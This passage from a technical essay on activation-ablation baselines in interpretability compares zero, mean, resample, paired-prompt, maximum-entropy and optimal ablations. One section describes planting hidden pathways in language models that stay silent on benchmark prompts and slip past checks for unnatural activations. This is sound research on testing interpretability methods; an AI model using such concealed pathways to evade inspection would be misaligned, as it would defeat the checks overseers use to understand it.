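Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives c + (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the point lies well outside the disc.

A swap that takes the first coordinate from c + u and the second from c + v leaves the disc only if u₁² + v₂² > r², which happens in about 9% of cases if the states are spread evenly over the disc. If the natural states lie only on the circle, almost every swap leaves the circle.

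In any number of dimensions, all swaps are safe only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. A square rotated by 45 degrees does not, so whether a swap is safe depends partly on which directions a researcher treats as components.

Real activations, as Li and Janson describe them, resemble the thin circle more than the box. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to that neuron alone produces a combination that would almost never occur. Researchers who ablate input features, such as pixels, can reduce this problem by drawing the replacement from the values the feature takes given the others. Inside a network, this method would return nearly the original value, so the ablation would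 do almost nothing.

For this reason Li and Janson doubt that an internal intervention is objectionable merely because it is off-distribution. An unnatural combination is harmless if later layers treat the old and new values alike, and even a natural one can mislead. They imagine a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the other input does produce that state.

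Requiring the whole state to be natural would also defeat the purpose of ablating one component. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that replacing the residual stream at every position of one layer with its values from a second prompt has exactly the same effect as switching to the second prompt. The result holds for prompts of equal length in models where each block reads only the previous block's output. If a patch makes an entire layer match a real input, the rest of the run is the same as that input's run. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still came from the original review. The partial patch gives information about the individual word only because it mixes activations from the two reviews.

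### How much the mixture changes the result

The size of this problem varies, and experimenters can measure it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare four runs. Let Y(p, q) be the output when a component has its value from prompt q and everything that bypasses it comes from prompt p. For a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt b, the interaction is

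interaction = Y(a, a) − Y(b, a) − Y(a, b) + Y(b, b)

If the interaction is zero, changing the component's value has the same effect whichever prompt supplies the rest of the state. The interaction is always zero when the later layers compute a linear function plus a constant between the four states. Otherwise, it can be larger when the component moves farther, the rest of the state moves farther, or the later computation has more curvature.

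The measured effect of an attention head can depend heavily on the surrounding activations, even when every replacement is a value the head naturally produces. For one head in the indirect-object circuit, replacing its output on a normal prompt with its output on a three-name prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Putting its normal output into a run on the three-name prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58. Both experiments switched the head between the same two outputs, so only the surrounding activations differed. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the two procedures' rankings of the heads correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the names, but at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

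The interaction can make a larger ablation less harmful. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with outputs from three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but they push towards the wrong name when only the circuit heads are replaced.

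### When later layers compensate

Natural replacement values can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, replacing one attention layer's activations with those from other prompts caused another layer to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such compensation is the network's ordinary operation observed in an unusual way, though it might look like a backup mechanism that the intervention switched on.

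They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They set these core neurons to a series of values, measured on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its own value, at −1 it has its value on the paired statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution E of a later component then followed

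E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

where γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they opposed the core signal in the unmodified model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that nothing new switches on when the core neuron is ablated. The downstream values change, but the mechanism stays the same.

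The midpoint between a neuron's values on two prompts is a value that neither prompt produces, yet the later components responded to it much as the line predicted, which weakens the case against averages. The squared readout is a counterexample, since its output at 5 differs from its output at 4 and 6. Whether an in-between value is safe therefore depends on which component reads it. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levelled off beyond −1. A zero or a dataset average corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so it can fall outside the range where the line holds.

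### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues divide departures from natural states into harmless and pernicious ones. Their main class of harmless departures consists of changes that later computation ignores. If ψ is that computation and X is a set of states, they define its behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = all v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Suppose a network's output depends on the exact value of one number but only on the sign of a second. On real inputs, the pair is either (10, 9) or (2, 1). Replacing the 9 with the 1 from the other input gives (10, 1), which never occurs on real inputs. The output is the same as for (10, 9) because 9 and 1 are both positive, so using this unnatural pair doesn't invalidate a claim about the output.

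A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, a state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), and three units read it:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

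| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift works in both cases, but for the first B state it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The answer alone would not reveal this. The last row shows a different problem with averages. The average of two genuine A states activates none of the units, so the network does not classify it as A.

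A departure can also pass every test yet produce abnormal behavior in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer and a number representing context. The shifted B state gives the expected answer A when the context number is below 0.75. It gives the third answer when the number is between 0.75 and 1, although a context in that range would not normally trigger that answer.

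### Hidden pathways planted in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so researchers cannot easily test methods for spotting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by building hidden pathways into four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Each pathway fires only when the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the models' normal behaviour on those prompts is unchanged.

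The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it made the model give the answer for the other prompt in the pair. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations.

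Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations at the point of intervention identifies wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two distance measures used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the gender task, the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small change to the activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

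They then looked downstream. Their test limits every later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the margin between the two answers disappears. A second version first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations. These are the scores on the gender task:

| Model | Distance to nearest natural state | Range limits, visible pathways | Range limits, in-range pathways | Natural combinations, in-range pathways |
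|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Visible pathways push individual neurons outside their usual ranges. Good scores on these pathways are mainly a sanity check, because limiting the neurons' ranges nearly switches the pathway off. In-range pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural. Checking neurons one at a time misses that combination, for the same reason that resampling one component does not guarantee a natural state.

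These results weaken a common safeguard, checking that altered activations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3, reports that its altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and stayed within natural variation. The alterations were equally small at several token positions but affected the output at only one. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it does not show that the effect came through the model's usual mechanism. Moving altered activations back towards natural ones has a similar limit. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a model trained on a billion activations, which made the language model's text more fluent. But their model handles one token's activation at a time, so it cannot check whether the result fits the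 rest of the prompt.

### Searching for an intervention that works

Optimisation makes hidden pathways a much bigger problem. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction in the residual stream such that copying its value from another prompt produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

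Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how a search can go wrong without anyone planting a pathway. The search can combine two directions, one that varies between prompts but has no effect downstream and one that affects the output but hardly varies. Copying a value along the combined direction then uses the variation in the first to activate the second. According to Liu and Chen, other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice.

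Tanyel and Ayvaz found another warning sign in a small Qwen model, where one learned direction in the final state moved the answer about three times as far as switching the entire input did. The rest of that state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they searched for a direction that matched the effect of the full switch instead of one with the largest possible effect. Optimal ablation also searches for a value by its effect on the output, so the same suspicion applies.

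Liu and Chen also examined the four models without planted pathways. In standard interventions, including copying the whole stream at one position, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. They then made the search harder by excluding the directions in which the model's activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one such direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes showed this dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the agreement task did (49 of 154 with one direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). Because these models have no planted pathways to switch off, these cases are only candidates for successes that work through the wrong mechanism.

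The low rates elsewhere apply only to visible pathways, because on models with planted pathways the same measure detected 80% to 94% of the visible cases but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. Liu and Chen also did not test zero, mean or resample ablation. Their interventions were meant to produce a specific other answer, so the rates may differ for ablations meant only to remove a contribution.

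### How far reachability can rank the baselines

If only the replaced value has to be natural, resampling and paired prompts meet the requirement, zero meets it for components that actually turn off, and the mean usually fails. But this reading of the requirement has the least bearing on whether the result is misleading, as the cancellation example and the single attention head show.

No baseline fully meets the requirement that the combination be natural, so baselines can only be ranked by how close they come. Closely matched paired prompts come closer than random draws, but a pair that differs more can lose much of that advantage, as happened with the three-name prompts. A closer pair also tests less of what the component does.

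No baseline guarantees by itself that the downstream computation will be natural. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can be safe if downstream components respond to it linearly, but misleading if they don't. Researchers therefore have to test whether the computation is natural for each component and set of inputs.

A failed test counts against a result only if the claim is about how the network ordinarily operates. The zeroed state is the right one to study for an engineer who intends to delete a head, however unnatural that state is. Liu and Chen say that unusual downstream computation may be acceptable when the claim is only that a direction is enough to control behaviour. Grant and colleagues argue that nobody can list every harmless departure from natural states without assuming that some scientific claims matter more than others.

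In the cancellation example, with h₁ held at 1, the output is 1 rather than −1 because h₂ is 1 rather than 3. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the network uses h₂ to determine its output on real inputs.

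## Maximum-entropy and uninformative baselines

A researcher who cannot say which replacement value is natural might instead look for one that assumes as little as possible. Entropy gives this idea a precise form. It measures how uncertain an outcome is, given the probability p of each possibility:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. For a fixed list of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. The usual argument for a maximum-entropy distribution is that any other choice adds an unjustified assumption.

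Three different proposals use this argument:

- Draw the replacement evenly from all the values it could take.
- Choose an input that leaves the network's output as undecided as possible.
- Hold fixed whatever a hypothesis says matters, and spread everything else out as far as the data allow.

### Giving every value equal weight

Philosophers of biology needed a distribution of this kind to measure causal specificity, which is how finely a cause controls its effect. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) proposed a measure based on information theory and applied it to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make mRNA. The paper showed that specificity is well defined only when each state of the cause has been assigned a probability.

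Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives every state the same probability. The resulting measure, effective information, is the mutual information between the state an experimenter sets and the state that follows:

effective information = average over states of D(effects of setting that state ‖ effects averaged over all states)

D is relative entropy, which is zero if setting the state produces the same effects as the average and grows as the two sets of effects diverge. In one of Hoel's examples, a light switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off scores 1 bit, while a dial that reliably selects one of 256 brightness levels scores 8 bits.

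Using the actual distribution can give a very different answer. If people leave the lamp on 99% of the time, the switch's position and the lamp's state share only 0.08 bits, which is the factual influence Janzing and colleagues wanted to measure. Weighting both positions equally gives 1 bit however people use the switch, because the result then depends only on what each position does. Hoel wants this property because a causal structure should not change when people's habits do.

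Hoel defends equal weights by comparing them with randomised trials, and *A Primer on Causal Emergence* makes the same comparison with an A/B test, in which each version goes to half of the cases. But a randomised trial is informative because the treatment is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. A trial that gives a drug to a random 10% of patients still shows how patients respond with and without it. The analogy therefore supports breaking the link between a component and the rest of the network, which resampling also does, but it does not support equal weights in particular.

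### What counts as one value

Equal weights also require a list of the possible values, and the result depends on how the list divides them. Schaffer's railway switch has three settings, one of which wrecks the train. With equal weights, the mutual information between the setting and the train's arrival is 0.92 bits. If an engineer describes the same switch but splits the wrecking setting into "broken to the left" and "broken to the right", the chance of a wreck rises from a third to a half and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

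Hoel's own work includes a larger example, a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it stays put. If we set the system to each of the eight states equally often, effective information is about 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). If we group the first seven states into one and set each of the two resulting states half the time, it rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence and concludes that a coarse description can capture a system's causal structure better than a detailed one.

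The increase comes entirely from the change in weights. Setting the eighth state half the time, and each of the others one time in fourteen, gives 1 bit without any grouping. If we group the states but keep their original combined weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the result stays at 0.54. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on these grounds in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, arguing that each group's weight should be the sum of its members' weights.

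Hoel describes the same mechanism and regards it as a strength. Hoel argues that choosing a scale of description brings the interventions closer to the distribution that achieves channel capacity, which Janzing and colleagues called potential influence. Leaving states out can have the same effect. In another of Hoel's eight-state systems, six states lead to any of the eight at random and two always stay put. Leaving out the six raises effective information from 0.63 bits to 1 bit. But on this account, equal weights over the most detailed list of states are not special either, because they achieve channel capacity only when the system's transition probabilities are suitably symmetric.

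A further problem, raised by Eberhardt and Lee (2022) in *Causal Emergence*, is that an intervention on a group of states can be ambiguous. "Set the system to the first group" does not specify which of the seven states to use, and they may have different effects. Hoel averages over the seven states equally. Eberhardt and Lee trace the ambiguity to such averaging and to the maximum-entropy distribution, which they call "extraneous to the system under investigation". Hoel answers the charge that experimenters impose the distribution by saying that nature may also drive a system with some regular pattern of inputs. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the right distribution depend on the system's circumstances, and that distribution need not be uniform.

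Activations make the problem worse because they are continuous and have no obvious limits. In the toy example, we drew values for the uninformative baseline from the range 0 to 10, but we could have chosen another range with the same centre.

| Range | Δ, copy readout | Δ, squared readout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 2.33 | 1.53 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.33 | 109.33 |
| −10 to 20 | 76 | 9,976 |

With the narrowest range, the copy readout appears to depend more on the component. With the two wider ranges, the squared readout appears to depend more on it, by a factor of 12 or 131. The recoding test showed that rewriting the component in cubed units also changed the result. Taken literally, an activation's possible values are all the numbers the computer can store, up to 65,504 in one common 16-bit format. Almost any network would break if its activations came from that whole range.

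Equal weights are easier to defend when the possible values form a short list that everyone accepts, such as the four bases of DNA. Using them shows what a cause could do if every value were equally likely, but an engineer worried about a fault would still need to know which faulty values are likely.

### Sharing out credit from a neutral input

The search for an uninformative baseline has gone furthest in work on input features, such as the pixels of an image. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, divides the credit for a network's output among the features. The researcher chooses a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and adds up the slope of the output f with respect to each feature along the way:

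credit for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The path matters because the slope at the input alone can be misleading. Suppose the output rises one for one with a single feature until the feature reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a value of 3 the slope is 0, as though the feature did nothing. On the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is ⅓ and the credit is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is how much the output rose.

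In general, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. They therefore explain why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′), so changing the baseline changes what they explain.

Researchers usually want the baseline x′ to represent missing information, and zero is a common choice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent missing data. Blood sugar would also get no credit if a patient's level really were zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero. A black baseline image likewise gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up the object in the picture.

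Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids blindness to one colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match the original at some pixels by chance, although averaging over many draws reduces this problem. They ask whether using a distribution instead of a single baseline merely postpones the problem, since someone must then choose the distribution.

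### Searching for an undecided output

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, tries to settle the matter by consulting the model. Black looks uninformative to people, but it is highly informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan therefore searches for the input that maximises the entropy of the model's output:

baseline = the x that maximises H(softmax(f(x)))

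Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The search produces a single baseline for each model, which researchers can then use for every input.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets with known relevant features. The credits were closest to the truth when the baseline was near the point of highest output entropy. The true credits are unknown for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so Tan combined the results of 17 existing methods as a stand-in. In two networks whose output entropy was highest far from zero, the best baseline also moved away from zero, but it did not exactly match the point of highest entropy.

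Tan then compared baselines by replacing the pixels that received positive credit and measuring how much less certain the network's output became. Higher scores in this table are better. One version of Tan's baseline uses the same value for every pixel, and the other lets the value vary between pixels.

| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR10 |
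|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Training average | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The test favours Tan's baselines, because it replaces pixels with maximum-entropy values and scores the result by output entropy. Even so, Gaussian noise did slightly better on ResNet18. The result on the convolutional network is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the free version lost to both the single-value version and zeros. The free search covers every single-value image and many others, so its best output entropy should be at least as high, and it should have won if higher output entropy meant a better baseline.

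### Undecided is not the same as uninformed

An ambiguous picture and a blank one can both lead a classifier to give every class the same probability. Suppose a network computes a score by subtracting the evidence for a dog from the evidence for a cat, so a score of 0 means that both animals are equally likely. A photograph with 5 units of cat evidence and 2 of dog evidence has a score of 3. We can apply integrated gradients to this photograph with three baselines that all have a score of 0.

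| Baseline (cat, dog) | Credit for cat evidence | Credit for dog evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5 | −2 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 3 |

Every baseline gives the maximum output entropy of 1 bit, and the credits always add up to 3. But the first baseline contains no evidence, while the last contains strong evidence for both animals that cancels out. Relative to the last baseline, the photograph is classified as a cat entirely because it has so little dog evidence. Tan's criterion does not distinguish between these baselines, so the search algorithm and its starting point determine which one is used.

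The inference also fails in the other direction, because an uninformative input need not produce a uniform output. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a well-calibrated network given an uninformative scan would put the chance of a tumour at 1%. Raising it to 50% would take strong evidence of a tumour. Similarly, a language model with no useful context should give common words a higher probability than rare ones.

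Researchers could run the same search on a component's activation, but this would find the value that makes the network's decision most uncertain. Spoofing could account for much of the damage that value causes.

### Starting from the output instead of the input

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference point directly as an output that gives all classes equal probability. The method starts at the actual image and changes it in small steps until the prediction approaches that output. Taking the square roots of the probabilities places every prediction on a sphere, and the planned route follows the shortest arc between the two predictions. For a prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog, the halfway point to an even split is about 72% and 28%. The method then sums the gradients along the resulting series of images.

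Because each series starts from a different image, its final image can retain much of that starting image. The baseline input therefore depends on the original input, unlike Tan's, even though the reference output is the same for all inputs.

An image can leave a neural network undecided while still plainly showing a cat, because changes too small for a person to notice can completely alter a prediction. To discourage such changes, Martino and Tschiatschek penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Without the penalties, the image changes were speckled and the credits scored worse on most measures. They therefore had to add an assumption about which images are reasonable to the requirement that the output be undecided.

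The FRInGe paper compares the method with ten others on six image classifiers. One family of tests starts from a blurred image, restores pixels in order of the credit they received, and tracks the model's confidence. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks in the version that also checks whether the size of each credit matches the change in confidence. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path gradually blurs the image. Blur Integrated Gradients scored highest in the version that checks only the order of the pixels, with 0.563 against 0.492 for FRInGe.

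Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the blurring method may have benefited because the test also used blur to remove information. If so, the comparison has the same weakness as Tan's. A test of attribution methods has to replace pixels with something, and methods that use a similar replacement have an advantage. Such a test can rank methods for one kind of missing information but cannot independently establish which kind is neutral.

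Martino and Tschiatschek say that what counts as an uninformative prediction depends on the problem. The even split is one possible reference, but they say the reference could instead favour one chosen alternative class or represent a tie between two. The credits would then explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "fox", or what broke a tie between them.

### The causal scrubbing theorem

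Chan and colleagues use entropy to describe a whole experiment. Causal scrubbing swaps activations wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. To analyse the result, they write the hypothesis as a tree that gives each branch its own copy of the input. In ordinary operation all the copies are the same, while scrubbing lets them differ. They prove two things:

1. Under scrubbing, the inputs to each step of the hypothesis have the same joint distribution as in ordinary runs.
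2. Of all the ways to choose the copies that satisfy this condition, scrubbing has the highest entropy.

The proof of the first claim starts at the output and works backwards. The reference input for the output comes from the dataset. For each earlier step, scrubbing draws a new input from those that give that step the same value as the reference input does. If each value occurs with its usual frequency, and we choose at random among the inputs that produce it, the chosen inputs follow the original distribution. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step in the tree.

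For the second claim, imagine a line that cuts across the tree and separates the output from the copies of the input. We begin with the line next to the output and move it back past one step at a time. Let y be the output of the step we are passing, x its inputs, and z the other values on the line. Since x determines y,

H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

The first claim fixes H(x) and H(y). We proved before moving the line that H(y, z) is as large as possible. The last term is the information that x and z share once y is known. It cannot be negative, and scrubbing makes it zero because it redraws x using only y. So H(x, z) is also as large as possible, and we can repeat the argument until we reach the copies of the input. When the number of possible inputs is finite, no other distribution reaches this maximum.

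The theorem shows that scrubbing adds no correlations beyond those the hypothesis requires, but not which correlations a hypothesis should require or whether a component's usual distribution is the right thing to preserve. We can see how much these choices matter by finding the maximum-entropy replacement in the toy example under different conditions.

| What we hold fixed | Maximum-entropy replacement | Δ, copy readout | Δ, squared readout |
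|---|---|---|---|
| A range of 0 to 10 | Uniform over the range | 9.33 | 109.33 |
| A mean of 5 and a variance of 1 | Normal distribution | 2 | 2 |
| The usual distribution of values | 4 or 6, at random | 2 | 0 |
| The value on each input | The original value | 0 | 0 |

Every row maximises entropy under its own condition, yet the damage to the squared readout ranges from 109.33 to 0. The third row is resample ablation. The last row corresponds to a hypothesis in which the component's exact value matters, so scrubbing is not allowed to change it. The case for resampling therefore depends on the reasons for preserving the usual distribution, not on entropy.

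Chan and colleagues do not try to maximize entropy either. They take some irrelevant activations from the same random draw, partly to preserve some of the usual correlations, though they say they are not sure exactly which correlations matter.

A hypothesis can satisfy the theorem and still be too vague to tell us much. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that scrubbing can fail to reject such a hypothesis. For example, if someone treats the whole network as a single step that produces the final answer, scrubbing may exchange only inputs with the same answer. Performance then stays the same, and we learn nothing about the components.

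Maximum entropy does not always make a test more demanding, either. Suppose a network's output contains a random error with a variance of 1, and a researcher writes the error as the sum of two equal halves. If the hypothesis lets scrubbing draw the halves separately, they partly cancel, and the variance of their sum falls to ½. The scrubbed network then appears more accurate than the real one, which can hide a loss of accuracy caused by a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

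## The constant that does the least damage

A maximum-entropy baseline depends on what a researcher assumes about a component. Li and Janson instead choose the replacement by how well the model performs with it. They present optimal ablation as a way to measure how well the model could have performed on a task, at best, without the component.

### The question in four parts

Each element of the question narrows the choice of experiment.

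- "Performance" means closeness to the full model's own output, averaged over the task's prompts. For language models, they mostly measure it by relative entropy, also called KL divergence.
- "This model" means that the experimenter changes only the component's value and leaves every weight alone.
- "Without this component" means that the replacement carries no information about the current input.
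- "At best" means that, of all the replacements that meet the other conditions, the least damaging one counts.

The third element requires the ablation to be total. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the component is set to the value a. A total ablation produces M(x, A) for some value A, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of x. This requirement excludes paired prompts and added noise.

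Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises

g(a) = average over task inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L is the loss. The intact model matches itself perfectly, so g(a) is also the gap Δ between the ablated and intact models.

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Suppose an experimenter draws the replacement A at random. Because A is independent of the input, the inputs that receive any particular value a are an ordinary sample of the task, and their average loss is g(a). The gap for the whole experiment is therefore the average of g(A) over the draws. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so

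Δ = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

Under the copy readout, for example, g(4) and g(6) are both 2, so resampling gives 2, while g(5) is only 1.

The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input. A replacement that depends on the input can beat every constant, for example by restoring the original activation. So the theorem does not rank optimal ablation against paired prompts, whose replacements depend on the input.

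### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson want the smallest gap because a replacement can do damage in two ways, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers process the input as though it were a different one, or can contradict the rest of the network's activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

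We can adapt the earlier two-input classifier so that the losses are finite. Suppose one head carries all of a network's information about which of two names a prompt repeats, and the intact network gives the right name a probability of 99%. Without that information, the network should give each name 50%, a KL divergence of 0.64 from its original prediction. If we instead replace the head's output with its output from a prompt that repeats the other name, the network gives the wrong name 99%, and the divergence is 4.50. The first case is pure deletion, and the second adds spoofing of the first kind. The second kind can occur if two heads carry the same information and we change only one. Their outputs then conflict in a way that no prompt produces, and the network might favour a word that is neither name.

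Resampling the single head gives a matching value half the time and a misleading one the other half, for an average gap of 2.25. If some constant leaves the network undecided, the best constant gives an average gap of 0.64. Both methods remove all the head's information about the input, so Li and Janson infer that resampling's extra 1.61 comes entirely from spoofing.

That inference is sound for total ablations, but it gives only a lower bound on spoofing. Suppose that every value of the head's output makes later layers strongly favour one name or the other. The best constant then does as much damage as resampling, 2.25, so the excess is zero, even though 1.61 of the damage still comes from false information. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation cannot remove all spoofing, because a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no value that conveys uncertainty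 about the input.

### Single components in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Li and Janson compared the baselines on the indirect-object task by ablating GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks one at a time. They fitted a separate constant for each token position. The paired prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones.

| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
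|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean, three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

They infer that, for the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 67% of the damage from the task mean, 82% of the damage from resampling, and 89% of the damage from zeros. The theorem already guarantees that the best constant does less damage than the other total ablations, so the measurements add only the size of the difference.

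A separate test compares optimal ablation with well-made paired prompts, which Li and Janson regard as the best earlier way to isolate deletion. Optimal ablation ranks the components more like paired prompts than any other method does, with a correlation of 0.907. But two methods can rank components similarly and still give gaps of very different sizes. The gap for the median component is nearly the same under both methods, but the average gap is more than eight times as large with paired prompts, so the methods must disagree widely about some of the components that paired prompts rate as most important.

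### Circuits

ACDC cannot easily use optimal ablation, because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. Li and Janson therefore designed uniform gradient sampling, a search that gives each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts these probabilities and the constants together. With 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the resulting circuit had 32% lower loss than the best circuit found with paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Fitted constants also gave the lowest losses on the greater-than task.

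Li and Janson conclude from this that paired prompts must cause spoofing as well as deletion. A paired prompt can leave useful information in place, while a constant leaves none, so if deletion were the only effect, the constant should do at least as much harm, but it did less. The comparison is slightly imprecise because each search produced its own circuit.

They also compared the circuits found by searching with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. With fitted constants, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-made circuit on the indirect-object task and 42% lower on greater-than. With the other baselines, searches found smaller circuits whose losses were 84% to 85% lower on the first task and 70% to 84% lower on the second. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuits probably do contain the important components, so the other baselines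 must make them look worse than they are. But fitted constants could also make up for what a mediocre circuit lacks, which would make any reasonable circuit look close to the best.

### Factual recall

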